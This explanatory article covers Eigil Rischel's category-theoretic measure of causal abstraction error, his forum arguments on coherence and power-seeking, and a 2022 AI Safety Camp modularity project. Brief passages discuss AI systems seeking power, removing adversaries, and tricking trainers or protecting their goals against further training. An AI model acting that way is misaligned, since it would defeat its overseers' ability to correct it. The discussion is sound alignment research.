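# Eigil Rischel's work on abstraction and the 2022 AI Safety Camp project on modularity

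## Eigil Rischel's career and public comments on AI

Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel is a mathematician who works in category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. Most of Rischel's published work applies it to probability, causal models and games. A causal model predicts both what a system does on its own and what it does when someone sets some of its variables from outside. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) proposed a way to measure the error introduced by simplifying such a model. In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a non-profit programme where people with varied skills work together on open problems in AI risk, studied a related question: why some trained or evolved systems divide into separable parts and others do not. Both topics concern when a complicated system has a simpler description that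 people can rely on. This matters in practice for AI because a large neural network contains too many numbers for anyone to read one by one.

### Modularity, abstraction, selection theorems and categories

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact more within themselves than with each other. A desktop computer is fairly modular. The parts inside its keyboard interact closely with one another but connect to the rest of the machine only through a cable, so the owner can replace the keyboard without changing anything else. Safety researchers hope for similar structure inside neural networks. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* summarizes the work of an earlier camp group that tried to make networks more modular because that might make them easier to interpret.

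An abstraction is a simpler description of a system that keeps the information needed to predict what matters. One of Rischel and Weichwald's examples is a thermometer reading, which stands in for the momenta of billions of air particles. The reading is enough to predict whether a room will feel hot but useless for predicting where one molecule will go, so how good an abstraction is depends on what its user wants to predict.

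A selection theorem describes what kind of internal structure a selection process, such as evolution or training, will favour. An ideal theorem about modularity would show, roughly, that if training has certain features, the trained network will have separable parts.

A category consists of objects, maps between them (called morphisms), and a rule for composing a map from X to Y with a map from Y to Z to get a map from X to Z. When three maps are composed in a row, it must not matter whether the first two or the last two are composed first. Every object also needs an identity map, which changes nothing when composed with another map. Vector spaces and linear functions form a category. So do finite sets and random maps, where a random map from X to Y assigns each element of X a probability distribution on Y. Suppose a sunny day is followed by another sunny day with probability 0.8, and a rainy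 day is followed by a sunny one with probability 0.4. Composing this random map with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead. If today is sunny, the day after tomorrow is sunny with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

In comments on the forum LessWrong, Rischel described category theory less formally, as the study of paths in graphs of dots and arrows, where some paths between the same two dots count as equivalent. It is concerned in particular with how paths relate to other paths. Rischel found this more intuitive than the textbook definition but still defended the textbook, arguing that the most important examples are sets and functions, where it is more natural to talk about one function from x to y than about a sequence of steps.

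### Academic work

Rischel began developing the ideas in the 2021 joint paper in a master's thesis at the University of Copenhagen, supervised by Sebastian Weichwald. The thesis, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, constructs a category whose objects are causal models and whose maps are transformations that preserve causal structure, then loosens it to allow transformations that preserve the structure only up to some error. By the time the joint paper came out, Rischel was affiliated with the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow.

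Alongside this, Rischel worked on Markov categories, an abstract setting for probability in which the maps behave like the random maps above. nLab's *Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel*, a page on a wiki for category theorists, lists a 2020 paper with Tobias Fritz on infinite products and zero-one laws (theorems showing that certain events must have probability 0 or 1) and a 2023 paper with Fritz, Tomáš Gonda and Paolo Perrone on comparing statistical experiments. MaRDI portal's *Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel* also lists "Fibre optics" and "Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics". The second is part of a programme that treats players in a game and machine learning systems as instances of the same mathematical pattern.

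Rischel has written a little about choosing what to work on. One model for this says that because it is very hard to be the best in the world at any one skill, a researcher should look for a combination of skills where nobody else is better at all of them. Rischel called this model extremely useful and reported using it to plan research. Category theory and causal modelling seems to be a fair example of such a combination.

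Rischel received a doctorate in 2026. *Markov Fibrations* (Rischel, 2026) addresses a long-standing problem about lenses, which are processes with two stages running in opposite directions. The forward stage is a function from X to Y. The backward stage takes an element of B and the original element of X, and returns an element of A. In a training step for a neural network, for example, the forward stage turns an input into a prediction, and the backward stage combines an error signal with the original input to produce a correction. A move in a game has the same structure, since the player sees something, acts, and later learns a payoff.

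Mathematicians had already extended lenses in two ways. "Optics" allow the stages to be random. "Dependent lenses" allow the kind of answer that comes back to depend on what went forward, which matters when a game branches and each branch has its own sort of payoff. The two are awkward to combine. Suppose every element i of a set I has its own set Xᵢ attached. An ordinary function from J to I gives each j the set attached to the element it sends j to. But if j is sent to either of two elements with equal probability, there is no single set to give it. Rischel's Markov fibrations use a weaker relation between the two families of sets, which is still strong enough to build lenses that are both random and dependent. Rischel uses them to define an "external choice" between random games, where a player reaches a fork and play continues down one branch, and to model the training of machine learning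 systems, whose data arrive at random.

Strathclyde awarded the degree on 25 February 2026. The university's entry for *Markov Fibrations* lists Bob Atkey as supervisor, while Rischel thanks Neil Ghani, Radu Mardare and Jules Hedges as advisors in the acknowledgements. Rischel did a good part of the work at Tallinn University of Technology.

### The modularity project

The camp team published its work as five posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to do what people want. McDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, describes the series as research into how to measure modularity and which factors select for it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, mentored the project during the 2022 camp, and it continued afterwards with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. LessWrong's page on *AI Safety Camp* dates the first two posts to 4 April 2022. The bylines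 of all five posts name Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq. As of March 2026, Rischel had comments but no posts on the Alignment Forum. Any link between Rischel and the project is therefore unconfirmed.

Rischel's writing about AI under that name consists of scattered forum comments. They are short and mostly technical, and several discuss what someone can justifiably mean by "most".

### Coherence and power-seeking

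Many people who worry about AI expect capable systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. One argument for this starts from coherence. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up where it started, with less money. To avoid such traps, an agent has to act as if it assigned a number, its utility, to every outcome and maximised expected utility. People who make this argument conclude that advanced AI systems will be utility maximisers and will therefore grab resources.

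Paraphrasing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Rischel accepted the first half but denied that the second follows from it. Coherent agents do fit the model of a utility maximiser, but so does almost any behaviour. A system perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of what it actually does and 0 to every other history. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives the examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A". Nobody would say that either one pursues a goal, yet there is no particular way to exploit them.

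Rischel then questioned the word "most" in arguments that AI will seek power. These arguments usually rest on the claim that for most natural utility functions, the best plan involves acquiring resources and removing adversaries. Even if that is true, it does not follow that most coherent behaviour looks like this. Suppose ten utility functions count as natural, nine of them recommend the same plan of gathering resources, and the tenth recommends sitting still. Nine of the ten utility functions then lead to power-seeking, but they account for only one of the two possible behaviours. Predicting what an AI will do therefore requires knowing how training selects among behaviours, which cannot be inferred from coherence alone.

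The logic seems right, and critics of Shah have mostly conceded it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace took up the objection in March 2021, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The idea is roughly that a system that already cares about several things does better by its own standards if it weighs them consistently, so there may be pressure towards goal-directedness even where coherence doesn't entail it. This claim is weaker than the one Rischel attacked, since it requires a system that already cares about something, but it matters more for forecasting.

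Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, later formalized the idea that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney found at least an element of truth in it, but warned that it may have limited predictive use because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring. Rischel's objection therefore remains fairly strong. Power-seeking may well turn out to be common, but the case for expecting it has to rest on facts about the goals AI systems acquire and the options open to them.

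### World models and the meaning of "most"

In an exchange with Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, Rischel discussed whether a system needs a world model, an internal picture of how its surroundings work, to steer outcomes reliably. One proposed counterexample was a computer that happens to hold a zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about) and a script to deploy it automatically. Such a machine could spread across the internet without representing anything about the internet.

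Rischel wanted to rule this case out by counting a computer's possible starting states, the vast majority of which contain no exploit and no script. If the script takes up 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, random memory matches it at a given location with probability 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. The only way to make such a state likely is to include the person who programmed the machine, and that person has a world model. On this view, the counterexample still depends on a world model, one step earlier in the causal chain.

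Flint replied by applying the same count to the programmer. The vast majority of arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms do not contain a person at a keyboard planning to take over the internet. An exploit is also far simpler than a human being, so if things formed at random, a computer with an exploit would appear sooner than a competent attacker. This reply is strong, because Rischel's test gives the intended answer only if it counts just the computer's possible states and takes the existence of programmers for granted. One could defend that choice, since programmers do exist and random memory does not write scripts, but the defence would then depend on how the world in fact produces computers and no longer on the number of possible states.

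The same difficulty came up in a purely mathematical discussion, where Rischel suggested a justification for treating all numbers in a bounded interval as equally likely. Nobody can measure a real number exactly, since it has infinitely many digits, but one can read off as many binary digits as one likes. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the uniform distribution follows. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, replied that the choice of digits already assumes the answer, because each binary digit happens to divide the interval into equal halves. If one takes the square root of the number that the digits spell out, the results also fill the interval from 0 to 1, but only a quarter of the probability falls below one half. Treating possibilities as equally likely always presupposes some way of dividing them up. Rischel had already granted part of this, since he doubted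 that there was a single right way to extend the idea to the whole number line.

### Cartesian frames

Rischel's most technical exchange was with Scott Garrabrant, who devised Cartesian frames to describe an agent and its environment together. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set for the environment, and a rule that determines which world results from each pair. It can be pictured as a table in which the agent chooses the row and the environment chooses the column.

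| | Rain | Sun with a breeze | Sun, still air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black umbrella | dry | burdened | burdened |
| Blue umbrella | dry | burdened | burdened |
| No umbrella | wet | free | free |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the last two columns. Merging the duplicates gives a smaller table, which Garrabrant calls the biextensional collapse of the frame.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
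| Umbrella | dry | burdened |
| No umbrella | wet | free |

Rischel asked whether this operation has a universal property, meaning a description that determines the result by its maps to and from other frames. Category theorists like such descriptions because they show that a construction involves no arbitrary choices. Garrabrant suggested thinking of the collapse as a reflector. Each frame would then need a map to its collapse, and every map from the frame to a table without duplicates would have to pass through that map in exactly one way.

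The problem comes from the definition of a map. A map from frame C to frame D has one function from C's rows to D's rows and another from D's columns back to C's columns. The functions must agree, so that for any row of C and column of D, looking up the entry in either table gives the same world. For the umbrella tables, the row function is obvious because both umbrellas go to "umbrella". The column function has to send "sun" back to one of the two sunny columns, but there is no reason to prefer either. Rischel made the general point that any choice works but none is natural.

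Garrabrant was unsure. The definition of a reflector, as Garrabrant read it, requires only that a suitable map exists, and allows there to be more than one. But the example shows that this does not rescue the proposal. Pick the map that sends "sun" back to "sun with a breeze". The rival map, which sends it to "sun, still air", cannot pass through the first one, because the first one never reaches the still-air column. The requirement fails whichever map one picks, so the collapse is not a reflector in this category. (It becomes one if we agree to treat the two rival maps as the same, but that changes the category.)

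Rischel proposed splitting the operation in two instead. Merging only duplicate rows works because the columns stay as they are and the map runs forward from the original frame to the merged one. Merging only duplicate columns also works, with the map running backward from the merged frame to the original. The full collapse then connects to the original frame by a zig-zag of one forward and one backward arrow, without any arbitrary choices. Garrabrant granted that Rischel might be right.

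### Early AI proofs in Lean

On 2 February 2022 OpenAI announced that a language model had learned to prove some school olympiad problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that the system trained repeatedly on its own successful proofs and after eight rounds solved 41.2% of the miniF2F benchmark, compared with a previous best of 29.3%. Two of the problems it solved were adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

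A discussion followed on LessWrong under the title *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, and Rischel was unimpressed. Lean offers "tactics", search procedures that fill in low-level steps automatically, and Rischel thought these had done most of the heavy lifting. One of the two IMO problems asks for a proof that, if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle,

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

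The model's proof is a single line. It calls a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic and hands it three facts, namely that the squares of b − a, c − b and c − a are never negative. Those facts are good hints, because the right side minus the left side equals

½[(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)²],

and every term is at least zero when a, b and c form a triangle. But the model only had to name the squares. Finding what to multiply them by, and checking that everything adds up, fell to the tactic. Rischel rated the other proof, which takes several steps, more highly, though still mainly as evidence for the power of traditional search.

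One reply pointed out that even a short line is hard to find blindly. A line of ten symbols, with 10 to 100 choices for each, has between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ candidates. The same person agreed that the one-line proof was not really convincing and that the result was not a huge breakthrough. OpenAI described the system as very far from the best students.

Rischel would have been much more impressed by a proof of an IMO problem in combinatorics or number theory, such as problem 1 or 5 from 2021. In problem 1, someone writes the whole numbers from n to 2n on cards, with n at least 100, and deals them into two piles. The task is to prove that one pile must contain two cards whose sum is a perfect square. The trick is to find three numbers in the range such that every pair adds up to a square. For n = 100, the numbers 126, 163 and 198 work, with sums 17², 18² and 19², and two of the three have to land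 in the same pile. An arithmetic tactic can check those sums instantly, but somebody has to think of looking for the triple.

The LessWrong post cites a community prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that an AI would win gold at the IMO in December 2032. OpenAI and Google DeepMind models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 by solving five of the six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports. By August 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved ten research problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade, according to Willison (2026) in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

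## A measure of what a simplified causal model gets wrong

People often simplify in stages. A climate scientist might replace wind readings at thousands of grid points with regional averages, and a colleague might later reduce the averages to a single index. If both report a small error, we would like to conclude that the index still represents the original readings fairly well. Rischel and Weichwald's central requirement is that combining two successive simplifications gives an error no larger than the sum of the two separate errors. An error measure with this property is compositional, and some obvious candidates don't have it.

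### Causal models and the maps between them

A finite causal model has finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable also has a kernel, which is another name for a random map like the weather forecast described earlier. The kernel takes the values of a variable's direct causes and returns a probability for each value the variable could take. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, the model as a whole gives

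P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y).

An intervention on Y deletes the factor P(y | x) and sets Y to a chosen value. Z then responds to the new value, while X keeps its old distribution, so intervening differs from observing. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain.

Rischel and Weichwald use a transformation with three parts to replace a detailed model with a simpler one. For example, the detailed model might describe a room with two radiators and a thermometer, while the simple model has only two variables, "heating" (on or off) and "warm" (yes or no).

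- The variable map matches the two radiators with "heating" and the thermometer with "warm".
- The measurement function converts detailed values into simple ones. Heating counts as on if at least one radiator is on, and the room counts as warm above 19 degrees.
- The intervention kernel runs in the other direction. It takes an instruction such as "turn the heating on" and gives a probability for each way of carrying it out, say one half for the left radiator alone and one half for the right.

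To predict what happens when someone turns the heating on, one can either use the simple model directly or pass the instruction through the intervention kernel, run the detailed model and measure the result. If the left radiator warms the room with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.5, the detailed route gives the average, 0.7. A simple model that also gives 0.7 is exactly right about this intervention, and one that gives 0.9 overestimates the probability.

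Earlier definitions of abstraction required the simple model to agree perfectly with the detailed one. *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a LessWrong review of work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, explains that intervening on the detailed model and then translating the outcome into the simple model's terms must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and then applying it to the simple model. Few useful simplifications meet this condition, so we need to know how badly they fail it.

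### Why the errors add up

A common way to compare two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows quickly when q gives very little probability to something fairly likely under p. Rischel and Weichwald show that this measure is not compositional. Their example, about an air conditioner and a temperature T, simplifies a model twice. Each step looks harmless, but the KL divergence from the original model to the final one is more than twice the sum of the divergences for the two steps.

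| | KL divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's error |
|---|---|---|
| First simplification | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Second simplification | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Both together | 1.52 | 0.37 |

In the example, Rischel and Weichwald write that T exceeds 1 in 0.01% of cases under the final model, but their formulas give about 1.2%. They probably wrote the proportion 0.01 as a percentage without converting it. The KL divergences in the table are correct, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

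A case with only two outcomes shows what goes wrong. Suppose a room overheats with probability 0.5 in the original model, 0.2 in the first simplification, and 0.02 in the second. The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.22 and 0.30, but the divergence from start to finish is 1.27. The second step makes overheating ten times less likely, which adds little divergence when measured against the first simplification, where overheating is already unlikely, but much more when measured against the original model, where it happens half the time.

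Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. To compute it, average the two distributions to get m = (p + q)/2, measure how far each is from the average, and take a square root:

d(p, q) = √[½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)].

In the two-outcome case, the steps now have distances of about 0.23 and 0.22, and the full change has a distance of 0.42, which is less than their sum. The abstraction error of a transformation is the largest such distance between the two routes over all the interventions that the simple model allows. For the overconfident radiator model, the distance between 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.18, and this is the model's abstraction error if it is right about everything else.

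To prove that these errors add up, call the detailed model A, the intermediate model B and the simplest model C, and pick any intervention on C. We can predict its outcome in C's terms with any of the three models, translating as needed. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the gap between A's prediction and C's is at most the gap between A's and B's plus the gap between B's and C's. By definition, this last gap is at most the error of the second simplification.

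That leaves the gap between A's prediction and B's. Both routes begin by translating the intervention on C into one on B, and both end by translating B's outcomes into C's. They differ only in between, where one uses A and the other uses B, and there the gap is at most the error of the first simplification. The shared steps cannot widen it. Merging outcomes can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one, and choosing at random among several interventions gives a gap no larger than the worst of them. Hence

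error(both steps) ≤ error(first step) + error(second step).

KL divergence also never grows when both distributions go through the same further processing. What it lacks is the triangle inequality.

### A guessing game

Rischel and Weichwald interpret an error such as 0.37 using a recognition game, in which a player tries to tell two models apart. The player picks an intervention, a fair coin flip determines which model produces the outcome, and the player sees the outcome and states how likely each model is to be the source. If the player gave probability p to the true source, the score is 1 + log₂ p. Answering "fifty-fifty" scores zero, being certain and right scores one, and being certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

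Take the models that predict overheating with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. If the room overheats, the best answer is that the 0.5 model is the source with probability 0.96. If it doesn't, the other model is the likelier source, with probability 0.66. A player who answers this way scores about 0.26 on average. This best average score is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance, provided that both use logarithms to base 2. (The figures in the table use natural logarithms. In base 2 the air-conditioner errors become about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45, which still satisfy the bound.)

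The real system can replace the detailed model in this game, so the game can be played as an experiment. A laboratory could carry out the intervention, mix the results with the simple model's predictions, and see how well anyone can tell them apart. If the error is small, even the best player, free to choose the most revealing intervention, does only slightly better than chance.

### The alternative based on metrics

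Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, had already proposed a different approach, which starts with a metric for the distance between two states of a system. For each intervention, they measure the distance between the state that the simple model predicts and the translated state of the detailed model, averaged over the background conditions. They then take the largest of these averages across interventions. They leave the choice of metric to the user, because one researcher may care about errors in predicting height while another doesn't.

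They also noticed that taking the worst case over every detailed intervention can be too strict. For example, one could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people don't intend that when they set a thermostat. So they allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, much like Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernel.

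Rischel and Weichwald argued against basing the error on a metric on states. One problem, which Beckers and colleagues had already encountered, arises in composition, such as when someone approximates a detailed model and then abstracts the result. The metric on detailed states measures the approximation error, while the metric on simple states measures the final error, and the two metrics may be unrelated. For example, a change from 18.95 to 19.05 degrees is tiny but flips "warm" from no to yes. If the simple metric counts that flip as a distance of 1, the abstraction has multiplied the error by ten. Beckers and colleagues could bound the final error only by including a factor for the worst such magnification. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this problem because it depends only on probabilities.

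But without a metric, the error doesn't depend on how far off a prediction is. If the true temperature is certain to be 20 degrees, a model that is certain of 21 gets exactly the same error as a model that is certain of 80. An engineer would find this absurd, and I think it is the best reason to want a metric. Rischel and Weichwald suggested a compromise, which is to use Wasserstein distances. These measure how much probability has to be moved and how far. They are also compositional as long as the translations between models never stretch distances, so somebody still has to choose metrics that meet this condition.

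### What a low error leaves out

The framework covers only finite models without causal loops. A thermostat responds to the temperature it controls, so modeling one in this framework requires splitting time into steps and treating the temperature at each step as a separate variable.

It also leaves out counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened to the same individual under different treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. Models of these two cases predict the same results for every intervention, so the error between them is zero, but they give opposite answers about whether a patient who took the drug would have recovered without it.

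Taking the worst case is cautious, but it lets one odd intervention determine the error of an otherwise excellent model. Calculating the error also requires a lot of computation. The version in Rischel's master's thesis involves checking every way of choosing a group of variables to intervene on and a separate group to observe. Ten high-level variables give 57,002 such choices, before counting the values each variable could be set to.

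The measure's most serious limitation is that an abstraction can have zero error because it has no content. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares two simplifications of a model of smoking and lung cancer. One keeps smoking and a health index and has an error of about 0.385. The other has a single variable with only one possible value, so both routes always lead to the same outcome and the error is zero, but a doctor could learn nothing from it.

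Zennaro and colleagues address this by using three other measures alongside the original error. To calculate the first, information loss, they translate an intervention on the detailed model into one on the simple model, run the simple model, translate its answer back, and compare that with the detailed model's prediction. The one-value model scores badly because its answer always translates back to the same even spread over all detailed outcomes, whatever the intervention. The other two measures start from interventions on the simple model. The four measures can favour different abstractions, so the choice depends on what someone wants to do with the result.

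Zennaro and colleagues translate high-level interventions into low-level ones with a standard matrix inverse, which treats all detailed versions of an intervention as equally likely. They acknowledge that this may be physically meaningless, and point out that the 2021 paper deals with the problem by making the map from high-level to low-level interventions an explicit part of the abstraction.

### Later work on causal abstraction

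*Abstraction between structural causal models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviewed the 2021 paper alongside several other formal accounts, all of which treat abstraction as a map that should be at least approximately consistent with interventions. Researchers then began to automate the search for good maps. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) takes its definition of abstraction and its worst-case Jensen–Shannon error from Rischel's thesis. So far, the thesis seems to have had at least as much practical influence as the joint paper.

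*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a related idea but does not cite Rischel and Weichwald. Most definitions of abstraction forbid merging two values that have different effects. Total cholesterol breaks this rule because it adds one type that raises the rate of heart disease to another that lowers it. Xia and Bareinboim allow such mergers by treating a high-level intervention as a distribution over low-level ones.

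In the main example, an insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another. If a simplified model merges the two into a single value, "cheap plan", the probability of success under that value depends on the company. One company sells the better plan in 80% of its cheap contracts, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A less reputable company has the opposite mix, which gives 0.26. In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan. The simplified model also needs an arrow directly from company to claim, because the company carries information about which cheap plan the customer has.

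Xia and Bareinboim tested this with coloured images of digits, reduced to a label of "light" or "dark". A neural model without the additional arrow never learned the right answer however much data it received, while the error of a model with the arrow kept falling. Their theory also covers counterfactuals, which the 2021 framework does not. But it constructs simple models that answer every high-level question correctly under this reading of interventions, so it doesn't measure how wrong other simple models are.

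Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, return to category theory and try to bring many of these definitions under one roof. They start with a set of queries, such as "what happens to Z if we set Y?", and maps τ that translate detailed values into simple ones. An abstraction has to satisfy

τ ∘ (detailed query) = (simple query) ∘ τ,

so it must not matter whether one answers first and then translates or translates first and then answers. Category theorists call a family of maps with this property a natural transformation. Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each causal mechanism in the simple model has to match a definite piece of the detailed one. This is closer to what someone looking for modules would want, since a simple model can make correct predictions overall even if its parts don't correspond to parts of the original.

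Lorenz and Tull credit the 2021 paper with studying how error bounds behave under composition, but their own theory covers only exact abstraction and assumes no causal loops. They leave approximate and cyclic versions to future work, and say researchers have not agreed on which definition of abstraction suits which situation. The approximate version matters most for neural networks, where the detailed model is the network itself, which researchers can fully inspect and alter, and the simple model is a proposed explanation of what the network computes. Such explanations are rarely exact, and a compositional measure of error would let researchers explain a network in stages while keeping track of the total error.

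### A selection theorem for abstractability

A proposal on LessWrong addresses why some systems have good abstractions in the first place, rather than how to judge an abstraction once we have one. The idea is to find the best simple model of a system with one variable, the best with two, and so on, then plot each model's error against its number of variables. A system with a low curve is easy to abstract. The hope is to prove a selection theorem showing that certain pressures lower the curve. Candidates include having to do well on changing objectives and a connection cost, which is a penalty on the links in a network.

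The shape of the curve might also reveal natural parts. For example, if there are two groups of two people each, a model with two variables could describe the groups and a model with four could describe the individuals, but a third variable on its own has no obvious use. We would therefore expect the error to fall only a little from two variables to three, and then clearly at four.

The original proposal assumes an error based on a metric, but Rischel and Weichwald's measure would make the curve easier to bound. If a system reduces to four variables with error 0.1, and that model reduces to two variables with a further error of 0.15, the best two-variable model has an error of at most 0.25. One could then bound the curve step by step, without searching every possible two-variable model.

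As it stands, though, the definition doesn't work, because anyone can bundle all the variables of a system into one variable whose values are the system's complete states. The result has one variable and no error, so every system looks perfectly abstractable. The proposal's suggested fix is to count possible values as well as variables. This would reveal the complexity of the bundled variable, but the one-value model would still look ideal, because it discards everything and so has no error, and it is as simple as a model can be. To exclude it, the proposal would also require the simple model to predict some chosen variable about as well as the detailed one does.

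Nobody has settled on the right measure of complexity, and the person who proposed the theorem did not know how to prove it. The suggested template is *Robust agents learn causal world models*, a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. The paper takes an agent that performs well across many changes to its environment and recovers an approximately correct causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone. This shows that selection pressure can force an agent to capture causal structure in the world. A theorem about abstractability would have to show that selection also gives the agent's own internals a simple causal description.

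## Why modular systems might arise: the team's arguments and its review of biology

Living things suggest that selection can produce systems with a simple description. Animals have a heart and a liver, though a single organ could in principle do both jobs. Biologists can make a bacterium follow a different chemical by swapping one of its receptor circuits, and can make a fly grow legs in place of antennae by altering a few genes. Researchers can imitate evolution on a computer with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate networks, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The resulting networks often do their job well, but usually almost everything in them connects to almost everything else. The camp team's first two posts, from April 2022, asked what real evolution has that these simulations lack.

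### Looking for an agent's goals

The team hoped that an AI system might keep its goals in a separate part from its world model and plans. People seem to do this to some extent. For example, someone who decides to go to Rome instead of Paris doesn't have to relearn how trains work. If researchers knew which conditions favour modules, they might be able to train systems whose goals they could find, inspect and change.

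The team illustrated this with a two-stage story. Researchers first train an AI while it is too weak to do harm or trick them, and correct its goals by trial and error. They then find and freeze the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) that encode those goals, while further training changes everything else and makes the system superintelligent. That training would also have to favour using the frozen part over developing new goals elsewhere. The team highly doubted that this would work and told the story only to show why the question matters.

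One reader thought the freezing might be unnecessary, because a system that had acquired the right goals should keep them as training continued. Bushnaq replied that to protect its goals, a system would have to understand its training and its parameters. A system too weak to trick its trainers is probably too weak to do that. This seems right, but freezing parameters doesn't preserve what they refer to. Suppose the frozen part favours whatever activates a certain neuron, and that neuron responds to happy people. If later training makes the neuron respond to something else, the goal changes even though the frozen parameters stay the same.

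### The Q score

Biologists usually measure modularity with the Q score, which compares the links inside modules with the number one would expect by chance. Simply looking for groups with few links between them doesn't work, as Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), because putting every node into one group leaves no links between groups at all. For a network with m links,

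Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_vw − k_v k_w / 2m] · δ(c_v, c_w).

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes v and w, counting each pair in both orders. A_vw is 1 if a link joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise, k_v is the number of links at v, and δ is 1 if the nodes belong to the same module and 0 if they don't. The term k_v k_w / 2m is the number of links expected between v and w by chance. If we cut every link in half and rejoin the 2m loose ends at random, each of v's k_v ends meets one of w's with a probability of about k_w / 2m.

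Two triangles joined by one link have seven links and fourteen link ends in total. If each triangle is a module, six of the seven links fall inside modules. Each triangle has half of the ends, so a random link would have a ¼ chance of falling inside each triangle, or ½ in total. Hence Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If all six nodes form one module, every actual link and every random link falls inside it, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0.

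Researchers score a network by searching for the division with the highest Q. Even in a random network, this search finds a fairly good division by chance, so the team subtracted the average score of random networks and rescaled the result.

The score can also miss small modules in large networks. In a ring of ten triangles, with one link between each triangle and the next, treating each triangle as a module gives Q = 0.65. Merging neighbouring triangles into pairs gives 0.675, so the search picks the pairs. In a ring of four triangles, the search correctly keeps them separate.

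The team's more basic complaint was that a neural network isn't really a graph. Someone has to decide how to turn its parameters into link strengths, and the team found no method that was clearly right. A network could even count as modular under one method but not under another. A score based on weights also counts strong links as communication, though they may carry no information. For example, a module might send a signal to its neighbour along two routes, one of which flips the sign, so the two copies always cancel. Or a neuron might have large incoming weights but never switch on, because a constant added to its input keeps it below the threshold.

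### Measuring the information that parts exchange

In July 2022 the team proposed measuring information directly. Mutual information is the number of bits one learns about one variable by observing another. If a neuron reacts only to whether a signal is positive, and the signal is positive for half of all inputs, the neuron receives one bit. If the signal is positive for nine inputs in ten, the neuron receives about 0.47 bits, however many digits the computer uses to store the signal.

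But two parts of a network can have high mutual information even if no signal ever passes between them. Suppose one part counts the ducks in a picture and another counts the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are correlated.

Subtracting whatever both parts share with the input doesn't help, because the input picture fixes every neuron's output, so the subtraction leaves nothing. In the team's example, A is a whole number, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to A. C clearly gets something useful from B, even though it could in theory have computed B's result from A.

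The team therefore turned to interventions, the same tool that Rischel and Weichwald used to compare causal models. The idea is to run the network while setting B to values drawn at random from its usual outputs, regardless of the input, and to see how C responds. The proposed measure is

I(B:C) = Σ P(b) · P(c | do(B = b)) · log₂[P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)],

where "do" marks an intervention. Tampering with the duck count leaves the shadow count as it was, so the measure correctly gives zero for those two parts.

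The team had no proof that this was the right formula and had checked it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. It fails on a very simple network. Let A be a coin flip, let B copy A, and let C output 1 if A and B differ. Normally A and B always match, so P(C = 1) is zero. Setting B at random makes C output 1 half the time, and the formula then divides by zero. Replacing P(c) with C's average behaviour under the interventions avoids this but gives a score of zero, because C is then a fair coin flip whichever value B takes. Holding A fixed while B varies gives the sensible answer of one bit.

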